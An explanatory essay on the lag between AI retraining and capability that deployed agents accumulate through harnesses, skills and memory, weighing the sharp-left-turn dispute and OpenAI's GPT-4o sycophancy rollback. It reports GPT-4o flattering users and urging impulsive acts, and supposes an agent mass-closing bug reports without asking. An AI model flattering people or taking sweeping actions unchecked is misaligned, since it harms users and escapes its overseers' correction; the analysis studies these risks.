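# How fast AI developers retrain their models, and how fast deployed systems gain capability without retraining

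## The two speeds and the dispute over genes and culture

An AI system in commercial use can improve at two speeds. From time to time, its developer trains the underlying model further and releases a new version. Between releases, the people who run the system, and increasingly the system's own software, improve the model's instructions, the tools it can call, and the notes it keeps.

Suppose a software company uses an AI model to sort its users' bug reports from 1 March to the end of April. In the first week the system mislabels many reports. A programmer comments on one of them, explaining which label it deserved and why. Every few days a second program gathers such comments and proposes a small edit to the system's instruction file. Somebody approves the edit, and every later run starts from the improved file. By the end of April the file holds dozens of these corrections, and the system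 also has a script for finding similar old reports and a page of notes on the parts of the code that tend to break. It now sorts more reports correctly than it did in March, even though the model's weights have not changed.

The company is invented, but Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes a very similar loop at Warp, which makes a command-line program for developers. Warp's sorting system missed a label, a maintainer explained on the spot what he had expected, and a scheduled program turned his comment into an edit for a human to approve. The piece is a customer story on the blog of Warp's AI supplier and gives no before-and-after error rates, so it is better evidence that such loops exist than of how much they improve a system.

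### What stays fixed and what changes

The weights are the part that did not change. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights, which it gets from training. In a first, very large run, the training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training turns a program that will continue any text into one that answers questions, writes working code, declines some requests and asks before it deletes a file.

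The developer then releases the model. Its weights usually stay fixed until the next release, so a user who corrects the model doesn't change them.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a period when developers improved their systems mostly by modifying or replacing the model. This works well for short, self-contained questions, but less well when one set of weights has to serve millions of people with different histories and preferences, or when a job runs for hours and involves a dozen tools. Developers therefore began to handle some of the work outside the weights.

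They moved it into the harness, which is the code and text around a model, including its standing instructions, its tools, its memory, and the loop that runs it. Many engineers call this scaffolding. A model and its harness together make an agent, a system that works through a task step by step instead of answering once. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run. A programmer gives the agent a failing test. The model writes a command, and the harness executes it, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which writes the next command. This continues until the tests pass. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resupply whatever the model seems to remember.

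An agent's performance therefore depends on its harness as well as its model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) kept the weights and coding tasks fixed and changed only the harness, and the amount of completed work changed. The gains were large where the working material risked exceeding the amount of text the model can take in at once. On two standard benchmarks where the material fit easily, the two harnesses performed similarly. Models and harnesses are not always developed separately, though. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, as saying that OpenAI trains its Codex coding models directly for the Codex harness.

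Tools are the easiest part of a harness to picture. An OpenAI team spent five months building a product in which, as Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, recounts, agents wrote every line of code. When an agent failed, the engineers seldom told it to try harder. They asked what it lacked and added that. Once they had connected it to a browser, for instance, it could reproduce a bug on screen and check its own repair. (The model may well have changed over those months too, so the harness cannot take all the credit for the team's speed.)

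An agent also accumulates lessons in two other parts, its skills and its memory. A skill is a stored file of instructions or code that an agent can load to do a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file when a task calls for it, so a company can add many skills without overloading the model. Memory is text that the agent writes as it works and reads later. Warp distinguishes the two by how they change, since someone alters a skill deliberately, while memory changes constantly without anyone deciding that it should.

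Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps memories as ordinary files in a store that many agents can share. A developer can trace each entry to the session it came from or roll the store back to an earlier state. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a later addition called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for mistakes that recur across agents, and rewrites the shared memory accordingly.

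We can call it deployment-time accumulation when a system gains a capability in any of these ways and keeps it while its weights stay the same. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which the agent reads a relevant skill from its store, acts on it through the unchanged model, and uses the outcome to rewrite the skill. With a different store, the same weights produce different behavior, which is all the idea requires.

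The lessons an agent keeps can be wrong. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents at IBM write lessons from their own runs. One popular lesson was to keep requesting pages of a long list until a page came back short. An agent using this lesson assumed that a full page had 20 items, but the service was sending 5 per page. When the agent saw 5 items, it concluded that it had reached the end and failed a task it had passed without the notes. Many runs had arrived at the lesson independently, but this showed only that the situation was common.

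### What a system can do and what it tends to do

So far "improve" has covered two different things. A system's capabilities are what it can achieve on an assigned task when it makes full use of what it has. Its tendencies are what it does in ordinary work, such as how long it thinks before answering, whether it reports a failed test or plays it down, and whether it stops to ask.

Changes outside the weights can affect both what a system can do and what it does by habit. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. The system could still do everything it had done before, since users could turn the setting back up, but most didn't, so they got worse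 work. Another change added an instruction to write briefly. Anthropic meant it to alter a habit, but it also lowered two models' scores by 3% on one evaluation. Capability and habit are distinct in principle, but anyone measuring them has to allow for changes to one affecting the other.

The distinction matters because developers do most of their work on a model's tendencies in post-training. Suppose the bug-sorting agent acquires, in its seventh week, a script that can close a thousand reports at a time. Its post-training may have included nothing like that power in that setting. Whether it checks with someone before using the script then depends on how well its earlier training in caution carries over, and on any rule the company put in the harness. Most gains of this sort are useful, and arriving between releases does not make a capability harmful, but training may not have had a chance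 to shape how the system uses it.

### Soares, Pope and the human precedent

People worried that capability might outpace such shaping before there were agents that keep notes. The best-known version of this worry comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, where alignment means, roughly, that an AI pursues what its developers intended.

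The argument draws on human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that standard well enough while people lived as their ancestors had. Then humans learned to reason about nearly anything, and they reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But they did not begin to pursue genetic fitness once they could understand it, and they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

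Soares similarly expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well across many fields at once, far outside anything it was trained on, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. He called this the sharp left turn. His reasoning is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training on enough of them pulls a system toward general competence, while nothing comparable pulls its aims toward the ones its developers intended. He thinks this could happen even if the AI does not rewrite itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

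He said he was summarizing a position more than defending it. He also granted that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available, so people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. That makes the prediction as a whole very hard to test. It includes a narrower claim that is easier to test, that a fast process can escape the control of a slow one that is supposed to govern it.

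Quintin Pope disputed that part in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He accepted that humans had made a sudden leap, but attributed it to culture. Most animals learn a great deal in their lives, but that learning is lost when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and genes change slowly. Human culture also passed on part of what each generation had learned. Since learning within a lifetime is enormously faster than selection (Pope gave rough estimates of the difference), progress sped up sharply once less of that learning was lost.

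On this account, the leap depended on starting from an unusual process that produced a huge amount of learning and then discarded nearly all of it. AI developers instead put their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. Pope listed three conditions that a developer would have to meet to repeat what happened to humans, and thought them absurd as engineering. One was to let a fast learner run with no supervision from the slow process that made it. Pope did not rule out very rapid progress by other routes, such as AIs that do AI research. But in a comment under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope insisted that speed alone doesn't amount to a sharp left turn, which means a sudden gain in generality together with a breakdown of alignment.

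Both sides were arguing about models that stopped learning on the day of their release. Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* when OpenAI's o1 was still a new kind of model. He observed that the public systems of the time could build on their own discoveries only during training or within a single context window, which is the text a model can process at one time. Such an agent is rather like Pope's short-lived animal, because it may work out something valuable during a session but loses the discovery when the session ends.

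Stored memory lets agents keep learning that used to vanish at the end of a session, the same change that Pope credited with the human leap. GitHub (2026) described the shared memory for its Copilot coding agents as a move from sessions that start from scratch to knowledge that grows with use. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, with the weights frozen. An agent built on the Mistral Large model, which kept notes and was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, reached 1.6 times the success rate of the same model without notes. When the agent received corrections after its failures, the ratio rose to 2.6. The three work for a company that sells memory software. Their agents also met the same requests repeatedly, so the result applies to recurring work and doesn't show how much notes would help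 with new requests.

Human oversight of this learning varies considerably. At Warp, a person approves each edit to a skill. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an industrial system that devises strategies for product recommendation and adds the results of live tests to its own store of experience. Human experts there intervene only to stop risks to the system as a whole, and they do not change the agent's strategies.

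### The question and what would answer it

Is the developers' delay in retraining like the delay of genes behind culture in size, in kind, in both or in neither?

The difference in size should be measured as a ratio, which is how much the fast process accumulates during one step of the slow one. Comparing calendar time would decide the question in advance, because human generations last decades and AI models have been in wide use for only a few years. The difference in kind concerns how the slow process can respond to what the fast one accumulates. Natural selection acts only through who leaves descendants, so it cannot take account of what people write or where a custom will lead. A developer can, at least in principle, read an agent's notes, see what it has begun to do, and train the next model accordingly.

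The size of the backlog of capability gained without retraining can vary independently of whether updates account for it. A developer might build up an enormous backlog but clear it at every release, which would resemble the human case only in size. A small backlog that updates did not account for would resemble it only in kind. If AI development resembled the human case in both respects, the evolutionary comparison would regain much of the force that Pope denied it, although a long lag still would not amount to a *sudden* failure of alignment. If it resembled the human case in neither, the lag would be an ordinary software maintenance problem, and worth managing as one.

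An answer needs four figures for developers: how long something that happens in use takes to influence a released model, how often models are released, what share of the accumulated capability each release brings under training, and how long users take to switch. For deployed systems, it needs measurements of gains on fixed weights, and checks on whether those gains level off, survive a change of model, or enter the next round of training. Counting changes to the harness is no substitute for measuring these gains. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, but when they ran 35 successive releases of one harness on the same unchanged model, the share of bugs it fixed did not significantly improve. Organisations need to be timed too, since a firm or a group of agents can get better at using a model that hasn't changed. For humans,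 an answer needs an estimate of how far genes lag behind culture, in units that allow comparison with the lag in AI.

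## How to calculate the lag between use and retraining

Suppose two developers each release new weights every 44 days. One stops collecting training data ten days before a release, and the other stops six months before. The second developer's newest model has had no training on anything that users' systems learned to do in the six months before its release, even though the release dates make both developers look equally fast. Even the first developer's model may have missed most of what those systems learned, if the update covered only a few popular uses.

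A calculation of the lag therefore needs four quantities:

- The accumulation rate, v, is how much capability a system gains per day while its weights stay the same.
- The release interval, T, is the time between one developer's successive updates to the weights of a model line.
- The data delay, d, runs from the last use that an update could learn from to the update's release. The developer spends it filtering data, training and testing.
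- The correction share, g, is the fraction of what has accumulated before the data cutoff that one update brings under training.

A unit of capability can be anything one can count consistently, such as one new kind of job that the bug-sorting agent can do. Training a model in how to use a capability doesn't remove the capability. For the script that closes a thousand reports at a time, the developer might train the next model on tasks where it could make sweeping changes, and reward it for checking with someone first. The gap is the amount of capability that has had no such training.

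Network engineers have a similar problem when sensors send readings to a monitor. They use the term "age of information" for how old the monitor's newest reading is. The survey *Age of Information* (2020) explains why sending readings as fast as possible doesn't keep the monitor up to date. The readings queue on the way and arrive old, so a slower sender can do better, but if it is too slow, the monitor has no recent readings. AI developers could have the same problem if they trained models faster than their testers could check them, because finished models would wait for testing and d would grow.

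*On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) defines the peak age, the staleness just before a new update arrives, as the previous update's delay plus the time between the two deliveries. *Age-Efficient Scheduling in Communication Networks* gives the average in the same form. For an AI developer, that would be d + T if each update corrected everything it could. Unlike a sensor reading, which replaces the whole previous reading, a model update may correct only part of the backlog, so the calculation also has to include g.

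### From one release to the next

The following model is a home-made illustration, not an established result. It treats v, T, d and g as constants.

Just before a release, the gap is U + vd. U is the part that built up before the update's data cutoff, and vd is the part that built up in the d days since the cutoff, too late for the update to cover.

After the release, training covers the share g of U, which leaves (1 − g)U + vd uncovered. The next release comes T days later and its data cutoff is also T days later, so another vT of capability falls before the cutoff. The backlog for the next update is therefore (1 − g)U + vT.

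If the backlog is small, a release removes less than accumulates between releases, and the backlog grows. But a fixed share of a larger backlog is a larger correction, so eventually the two amounts match. At that point gU = vT, which means that U = vT/g. Adding back the part that came too late gives the gap in the steady state:

- just before a release: v(d + T/g)
- just after a release: v(d + T(1 − g)/g)

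For example, let v be 1 unit a day and T be 44 days. *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (财闻, 2026), a Chinese report of a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that nine American and Chinese companies have averaged 44 days between their own successive models since April 2026. The values d = 60 days and g = 0.5 are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy.

The gap is zero on day 0. The first release, on day 44, corrects nothing because its data cutoff fell before day 0. The second, on day 88, can learn from the first 28 days of use and corrects 14 of the 28 units that accumulated in that time. The gaps just before the first five releases are 44, 88, 118, 133 and 140.5 units, and they approach 148. At that limit, 88 uncorrected units date from before each release's data cutoff, and the release corrects 44 of them, the same number that accumulates in the 44 days between releases.

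| Case, with v = 1 unit a day | T (days) | d (days) | g | Gap just before a release | Gap just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 44 | 60 | 0.5 | 148 | 104 |
| Release twice as often | 22 | 60 | 0.5 | 104 | 82 |
| Halve the data delay | 44 | 30 | 0.5 | 118 | 74 |
| Correct the whole backlog each time | 44 | 60 | 1 | 104 | 60 |
| Release twice as often, correct half the share | 22 | 60 | 0.25 | 148 | 126 |
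| Five hours for both T and d | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Halving the release interval cuts the peak by 44 units and halving the data delay cuts it by 30, so on these assumptions faster releases seem to help more. The difference is much smaller in the average over a whole cycle, which is 93 units with the shorter interval and 96 with the shorter delay. The advantage of faster releases also depends on g staying the same, because a developer who releases twice as often by doing half as much in each update ends up with the same peak as before.

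With the starting values, d is longer than T, so each update's data cutoff falls 16 days before the previous release. The developer has to choose the update's training data before seeing anyone use the previous model, and without knowing which of its corrections worked. The formula leaves this out, so it is probably too optimistic.

The calculation also counts from the model's release, but users take time to switch. For a user who always switches three weeks after release, the data delay is effectively three weeks longer. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of about six weeks for models in use, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel.

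A more serious problem is that the gap levels off only if every part of the backlog has some chance of being corrected. Suppose a tenth of what accumulates is in private notes that the developer never sees and that no other training happens to cover. The visible nine tenths would still settle at a peak of about 133 units, but the hidden part would grow by 0.1 units a day for as long as the notes remained in use. After two years it would add 73 units to the gap, and more frequent releases would not reduce it.

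### The same arithmetic in genetics

Biologists make a similar calculation for populations in a changing environment. Great tits, for example, do best when they time their egg-laying to the spring peak of caterpillars, and a warming climate keeps moving that peak. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes what happens in the standard model when the best value of a trait moves steadily. At first selection is weak and the population falls behind. As the gap grows, selection more strongly favours the individuals closest to the best value, until the population changes as fast as the best value does and the gap stays constant.

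*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives the classic formula for that distance, which is the target's rate of movement multiplied by the width of selection (how far an individual can be from the best value before it suffers much) and divided by the genetic variance (how much inherited difference selection can act on). *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* combines the same factors into a single measure of the strength of selection, s, and divides the fastest change that a population can survive by s to get the largest lag it can survive. If each generation closes a share s of the distance, this is the same as vT/g, where T is one generation, g is s and there is no data delay.

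Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, measure environmental change per unit of time instead of per generation, so they have to account for generation time explicitly. Species with long generations must evolve more per generation to keep up, just as a developer with a long release interval must correct more in each update.

The resemblance is limited, because a population that trails too far behind shrinks and dies out, while the release formula doesn't identify a gap of 148 units, or any other size, as dangerous. Kopp and Matuszewski also repeat an older warning that the genetic formulas are "deceptively simple", because they usually hold genetic variance constant. In large populations, a moving target can increase that variance up to fourfold as rare gene variants become common, which speeds up the response. The release formula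 probably has a similar weakness, since the correction share might rise when a developer notices a backlog and trains specifically to reduce it, or fall when a crowded release schedule leaves less time for each update.

### When capability grows exponentially

A constant v suits a system that picks up new jobs one at a time. If each improvement makes the next one easier, capability may instead double at regular intervals. The number of units added per day then keeps rising, so a ratio is more useful than a difference.

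Just before a release, the weights in use are T days old, and they learned from use that ended d days before that. The newest use they reflect is d + T days old. If capability doubles every D days, then over one such feedback cycle it multiplies by

2^((d + T)/D)

With d = 60 and T = 44, the cycle lasts 104 days. A system that doubled its capability every 104 days would end the cycle twice as capable as it was at the last point its weights could have been trained on. It would be four times as capable if it doubled every 52 days, and about 1.2 times as capable if it doubled once a year. If d and T were each five hours, a system that doubled every 104 days would gain only about 0.3% over the cycle.

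The units of time cancel out, so we can compare processes that run at very different speeds. A feedback cycle of 104 days with a 104-day doubling time gives the same result, 2, as a cycle of a thousand years with a thousand-year doubling time. For genes and culture, T is a human generation, d is effectively zero because selection acts directly on living people, and D is the time some cultural capability takes to double.

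Growth per cycle does leave out g, however. If updates correct only part of the backlog, the ratio of a system's total capability to the part that training has covered settles, just before a release, at

2^(d/D) × (2^(T/D) − 1 + g)/g

When g is 1, meaning complete correction, this formula reduces to the simpler one. With the 104-day doubling time, it gives 2 when g is 1, about 2.5 when g is 0.5, and about 6.6 when g is 0.1. Two processes with the same growth per cycle can therefore have very different backlogs. This matters for any comparison with genes, because one generation of selection may accomplish very little.

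The choice between v and D also depends on the scale of measurement. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, among other things, and uses the logarithm of that length. A straight line on this scale means that the length in hours doubles at regular intervals. Anyone who treated the line's slope as a constant v in hours would badly underestimate later growth.

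### Errors in the inputs

Release intervals in headlines are usually too short for this calculation because they combine several companies, and one company's release does not correct another company's model. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts a new flagship model about every 6 days across OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese companies, and every 19 days for OpenAI and Anthropic together. With the assumed d and g, those intervals would give peaks of 72 and 98 units. Anthropic alone averaged 46 days between releases in the first half of 2026 and 26 days after that, but even the 26-day average combines different model lines. Its three Opus models came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, about two months apart. For someone who uses only Opus, a T of 60 days gives a peak of 180 units.

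The number of updates doesn't show how much each one corrects. The five-hour case in the table comes from live training at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can turn users' reactions into new weights for its coding model as often as every five hours. In Cursor's tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures record how satisfied users were, not how much new capability came under training, so they don't measure g. But they are small enough that correcting half the backlog with each update looks implausible. If each five-hour update corrected 1% of the backlog, the peak would be 21 units instead of 0.6. At 0.1%, it would be about 209, which is worse than for the developer who releases every 44 days.

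More frequent releases can also make capability appear to grow faster when the underlying rate is the same. To avoid this, Epoch AI drew lines between successive record-setting models in one version of its analysis.

A gain on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, may also be a poor guide to v. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard test and 99.9% with a particular harness. The weights were the same both times, but a harness that suits puzzles may not help with a company's bug reports. Progress also varies between kinds of task when the weights change. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. One could estimate v for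 the bug-sorting agent by running the March and April versions of its harness on the same model, using a fresh sample of the reports the agent receives.

Finally, v may change with each new model. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its general capability index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for other models. These are trends across successive models rather than gains between releases, but a forecast that extended the earlier rate of 6 points would have greatly underestimated the progress of reasoning models.

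New weights can also make old improvements worthless. According to 新智元, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra advises users to delete detailed procedural instructions that now hold the model back, and Anthropic's guide warns that telling Opus 5 to check its work makes it check too much. If a system's stock of useful instructions shrinks after a release, some of them may have become obsolete without the developer having brought anything under training. Counting that loss as correction would make g look too high.

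## How long developers take to correct a model

Suppose the bug-sorting agent uses its new script to close a thousand reports, and two hundred of them describe real bugs. The company can reopen those and add a warning to the instruction file the same day. It takes much longer to train the next model to check with someone first. The developer has to learn of the problem, turn it into examples or a reward, train on those, test the new weights and release them, and then the company has to switch to the new model.

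### From a complaint to new weights

The developer may never learn of the problem. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly allowed it to use. If the company repairs its own instruction file and tells nobody, the developer won't learn of the incident through any of these routes. Developers learn of a fault sooner when many people run into it. OpenAI took about two days to learn of one such fault, described below. Jackson and colleagues report that at Cursor, where most interactions are short, a user's reaction to a suggested edit arrives within an hour.

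The next two stages are preparing the data and training on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this for ChatGPT. During post-training, OpenAI rewards the model for several things, such as giving answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. Staff often test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one updated model. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these steps take, and no frontier developer appears to publish this information.

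Testing is a little better documented. OpenAI runs its candidate models through standard test sets, has experts talk to them at length, checks them for dangerous behaviour, and finally gives them to a small number of users to compare with the current model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for and repairing weaknesses in that model's protections. It opened a limited preview on 26 June, and everyone else got access on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). Testing and staged release together may therefore have taken about a month. GPT-6 Astra's staged release was quicker. OpenAI, as quoted by 9to5Mac, offered it to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to other customers over the following days.

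Nobody publishes how long the middle stages take, so an outsider has to estimate them together. The simplest way is to compare a model's release date with its training-data cutoff, the last month from which the developer collected text for it. The table does this for Anthropic's Opus models. The launch dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the first three cutoffs come from its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Anthropic puts the Opus 5 cutoff at May 2026 and, in a later comparison of its models, the Opus 5.5 cutoff at June.

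| Model | Data cutoff | Released | Days from cutoff to release | Days until the next Opus | Age of the data by then, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 158 | 70 | 228 |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 75 | 42 | 117 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 117 | 57 | 174 |
| Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54 | 60 | 114 |
| Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 84 | | |

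These figures count from the last day of the cutoff month, so the true delays could be up to a month longer. The average delay from cutoff to release is 98 days, compared with the 60 days assumed in the earlier worked example. When each successor was released, the newest data in the Opus model it replaced was between four and eight months old. A new release doesn't always have newer data. Opus 4.8 had the same cutoff as Opus 4.7, so its data was six weeks older at launch than its predecessor's had been.

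A cutoff is only a rough estimate of the data delay, d. It applies to the general body of text, and a developer can add targeted examples or a new reward during post-training, long after it has stopped collecting web pages, so an urgent correction could take much less than 98 days. But a problem that appears before the cutoff doesn't automatically get into training, because somebody still has to recognise it as a problem and text on the web may hardly mention it.

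### How often new weights arrive

Nikkei calculated an average of 44 days between a company's releases since April 2026. 财闻 reports that this was a third of the earlier figure, which implies about 130 days before. Nikkei counted each company's own updates, so its average is a better measure than a count of all launches across the industry, but it can still combine several model lines from the same company.

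Counting several companies' releases together makes the average gap between releases much shorter. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. Across all seven, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. For Anthropic alone, the average gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. For OpenAI, it was 103, 52 and 35 days in the same years.

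The industry figure is shorter because it counts every company's releases. If seven companies each release a model every 56 days, and their dates don't coincide, a new model comes out every 8 days on average. A customer of any one company still waits 56 days. If seven more companies release at the same rate, the industry's average gap falls to 4 days, but the customer's wait stays the same.

The same thing happens inside a company that sells several lines. Counting from Anthropic's release notes gives these averages:

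| What one counts | Average days between releases |
|---|---|
| Seven companies together, 2026 to mid-July (Segreto) | 8 |
| Any Claude model, February to October 2026 | 24 |
| Opus, February to September 2026 | 57 |
| Fable, June to September 2026 (one gap) | 84 |
| Sonnet, February to September 2026 | 112 |
| Haiku, October 2025 to October 2026 (one gap) | 357 |

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and the company recommends the latest version for high-volume work. A firm might well use it to sort bug reports. That firm would have waited almost a year for a Haiku with new weights, while Anthropic was launching a model every three and a half weeks. The firm could have moved to Sonnet or Opus at a higher price.

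OpenAI's intervals are harder to count because it changed its model names during the year. The unofficial *AI Model Tracker* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March, and 新智元 dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April. GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the gaps are 49, 77 and 56 days, about 61 on average. At least one line then moved faster, with two updates in 56 days. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and the 26 October entry in its release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), mentions GPT-6.1 Sol as a model that customers already had.

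Developers also change models without renaming them, so the time between named releases can overstate the time between updates. *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, a copy of OpenAI's notes posted by tech234a (2026), includes a 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made its answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. An outsider can't rule out that a large developer updates some product every week. But OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, so its notes since then are probably more complete.

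Individual companies have sped up, but Segreto thinks part of the speed-up could happen only once. Developers used to save a year's improvements for one major model, and now they release them in smaller updates. If each update also corrects less, users' systems may be no better corrected than before.

### New models and retrained old ones

For a new release, a developer may repeat pretraining, the first large training run, on newer text. Or it may keep the base model from an earlier pretraining run and redo only the post-training, which is much less work.

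*70天超10款模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731 as having the same structure and size as the preview version, with only the post-training redone. OpenAI also used new post-training for each of the five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness that it released in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. That is about one update every ten weeks.

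Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may be another case, since they share a cutoff, but that doesn't prove they share a base. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Their input prices range from $0.10 to $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which suggests the models differ greatly in size. Anthropic could have trained several bases on the same text.

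Developers can often correct a model's habits by post-training an old base model. For example, they can use tasks and rewards to teach a model to ask before it makes sweeping changes, without a new pretraining run. An old base is a greater handicap when the correction depends on knowing about something recent, such as a tool created after the training cutoff. Developers can supply some of that knowledge in post-training or in the harness, but they have to know what the model will need.

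### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in April 2025 has the best-documented dates of any correction by a large developer. The company had trained an update that was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged people's doubts and anger, and urged some of them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

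OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. It doesn't say when the first complaint came. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it moved the traffic. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day.

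OpenAI had a partial remedy within about three days of the full release and a fuller one within four or five. Both came much faster than any recorded retraining of that kind of model, but neither trained the model to flatter less.

OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Before release, the new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the evaluation results and user feedback.

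After restoring the old weights, OpenAI still had to change how it combined rewards and add a test for sycophancy to its release process. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes plans to refine its core training techniques and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives a date for a retrained model, so even in this best-documented case, nobody outside the company knows how long the most lasting repair took.

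The April update was partly meant to bring in fresher data, which users lost along with the flattery when they went back to the old weights. The rollback therefore lengthened the lag for everything in the update except the fault.

Rolling back to the previous version worked because the fault had arrived with the new weights. Many problems caused by what a system accumulates during deployment do not arrive that way. The bug-sorting agent got its script from the company's harness, so the previous model would have the same script and even less relevant training. Rolling back would probably not help and might make things worse.

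Changing the instructions would help more, and the company could do it in a few minutes. OpenAI could reach all of ChatGPT's users overnight because it runs ChatGPT and writes its system prompt, but it doesn't write the instruction files for other companies' agents built on its models. Each of those companies would have to find the problem and add the warning itself. A hurried instruction can also have side effects, as Anthropic found when its request for brevity lowered two models' scores. The model also keeps its underlying habit, so the problem can recur in situations the instruction doesn't mention.

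A developer can also add a filter, a program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Because the filter is separate from the model's weights, the developer can reuse it with later models. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Filters work well for requests that are dangerous no matter who makes them, but much less well for actions like closing a thousand bug reports, which a user may sometimes want.

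The most drastic option is to withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, and restored access on 1 July. A withdrawal can take effect at once, but everyone who relied on the model has to stop work or switch to another, which may have even less information about their tools.

### Training on users every few hours

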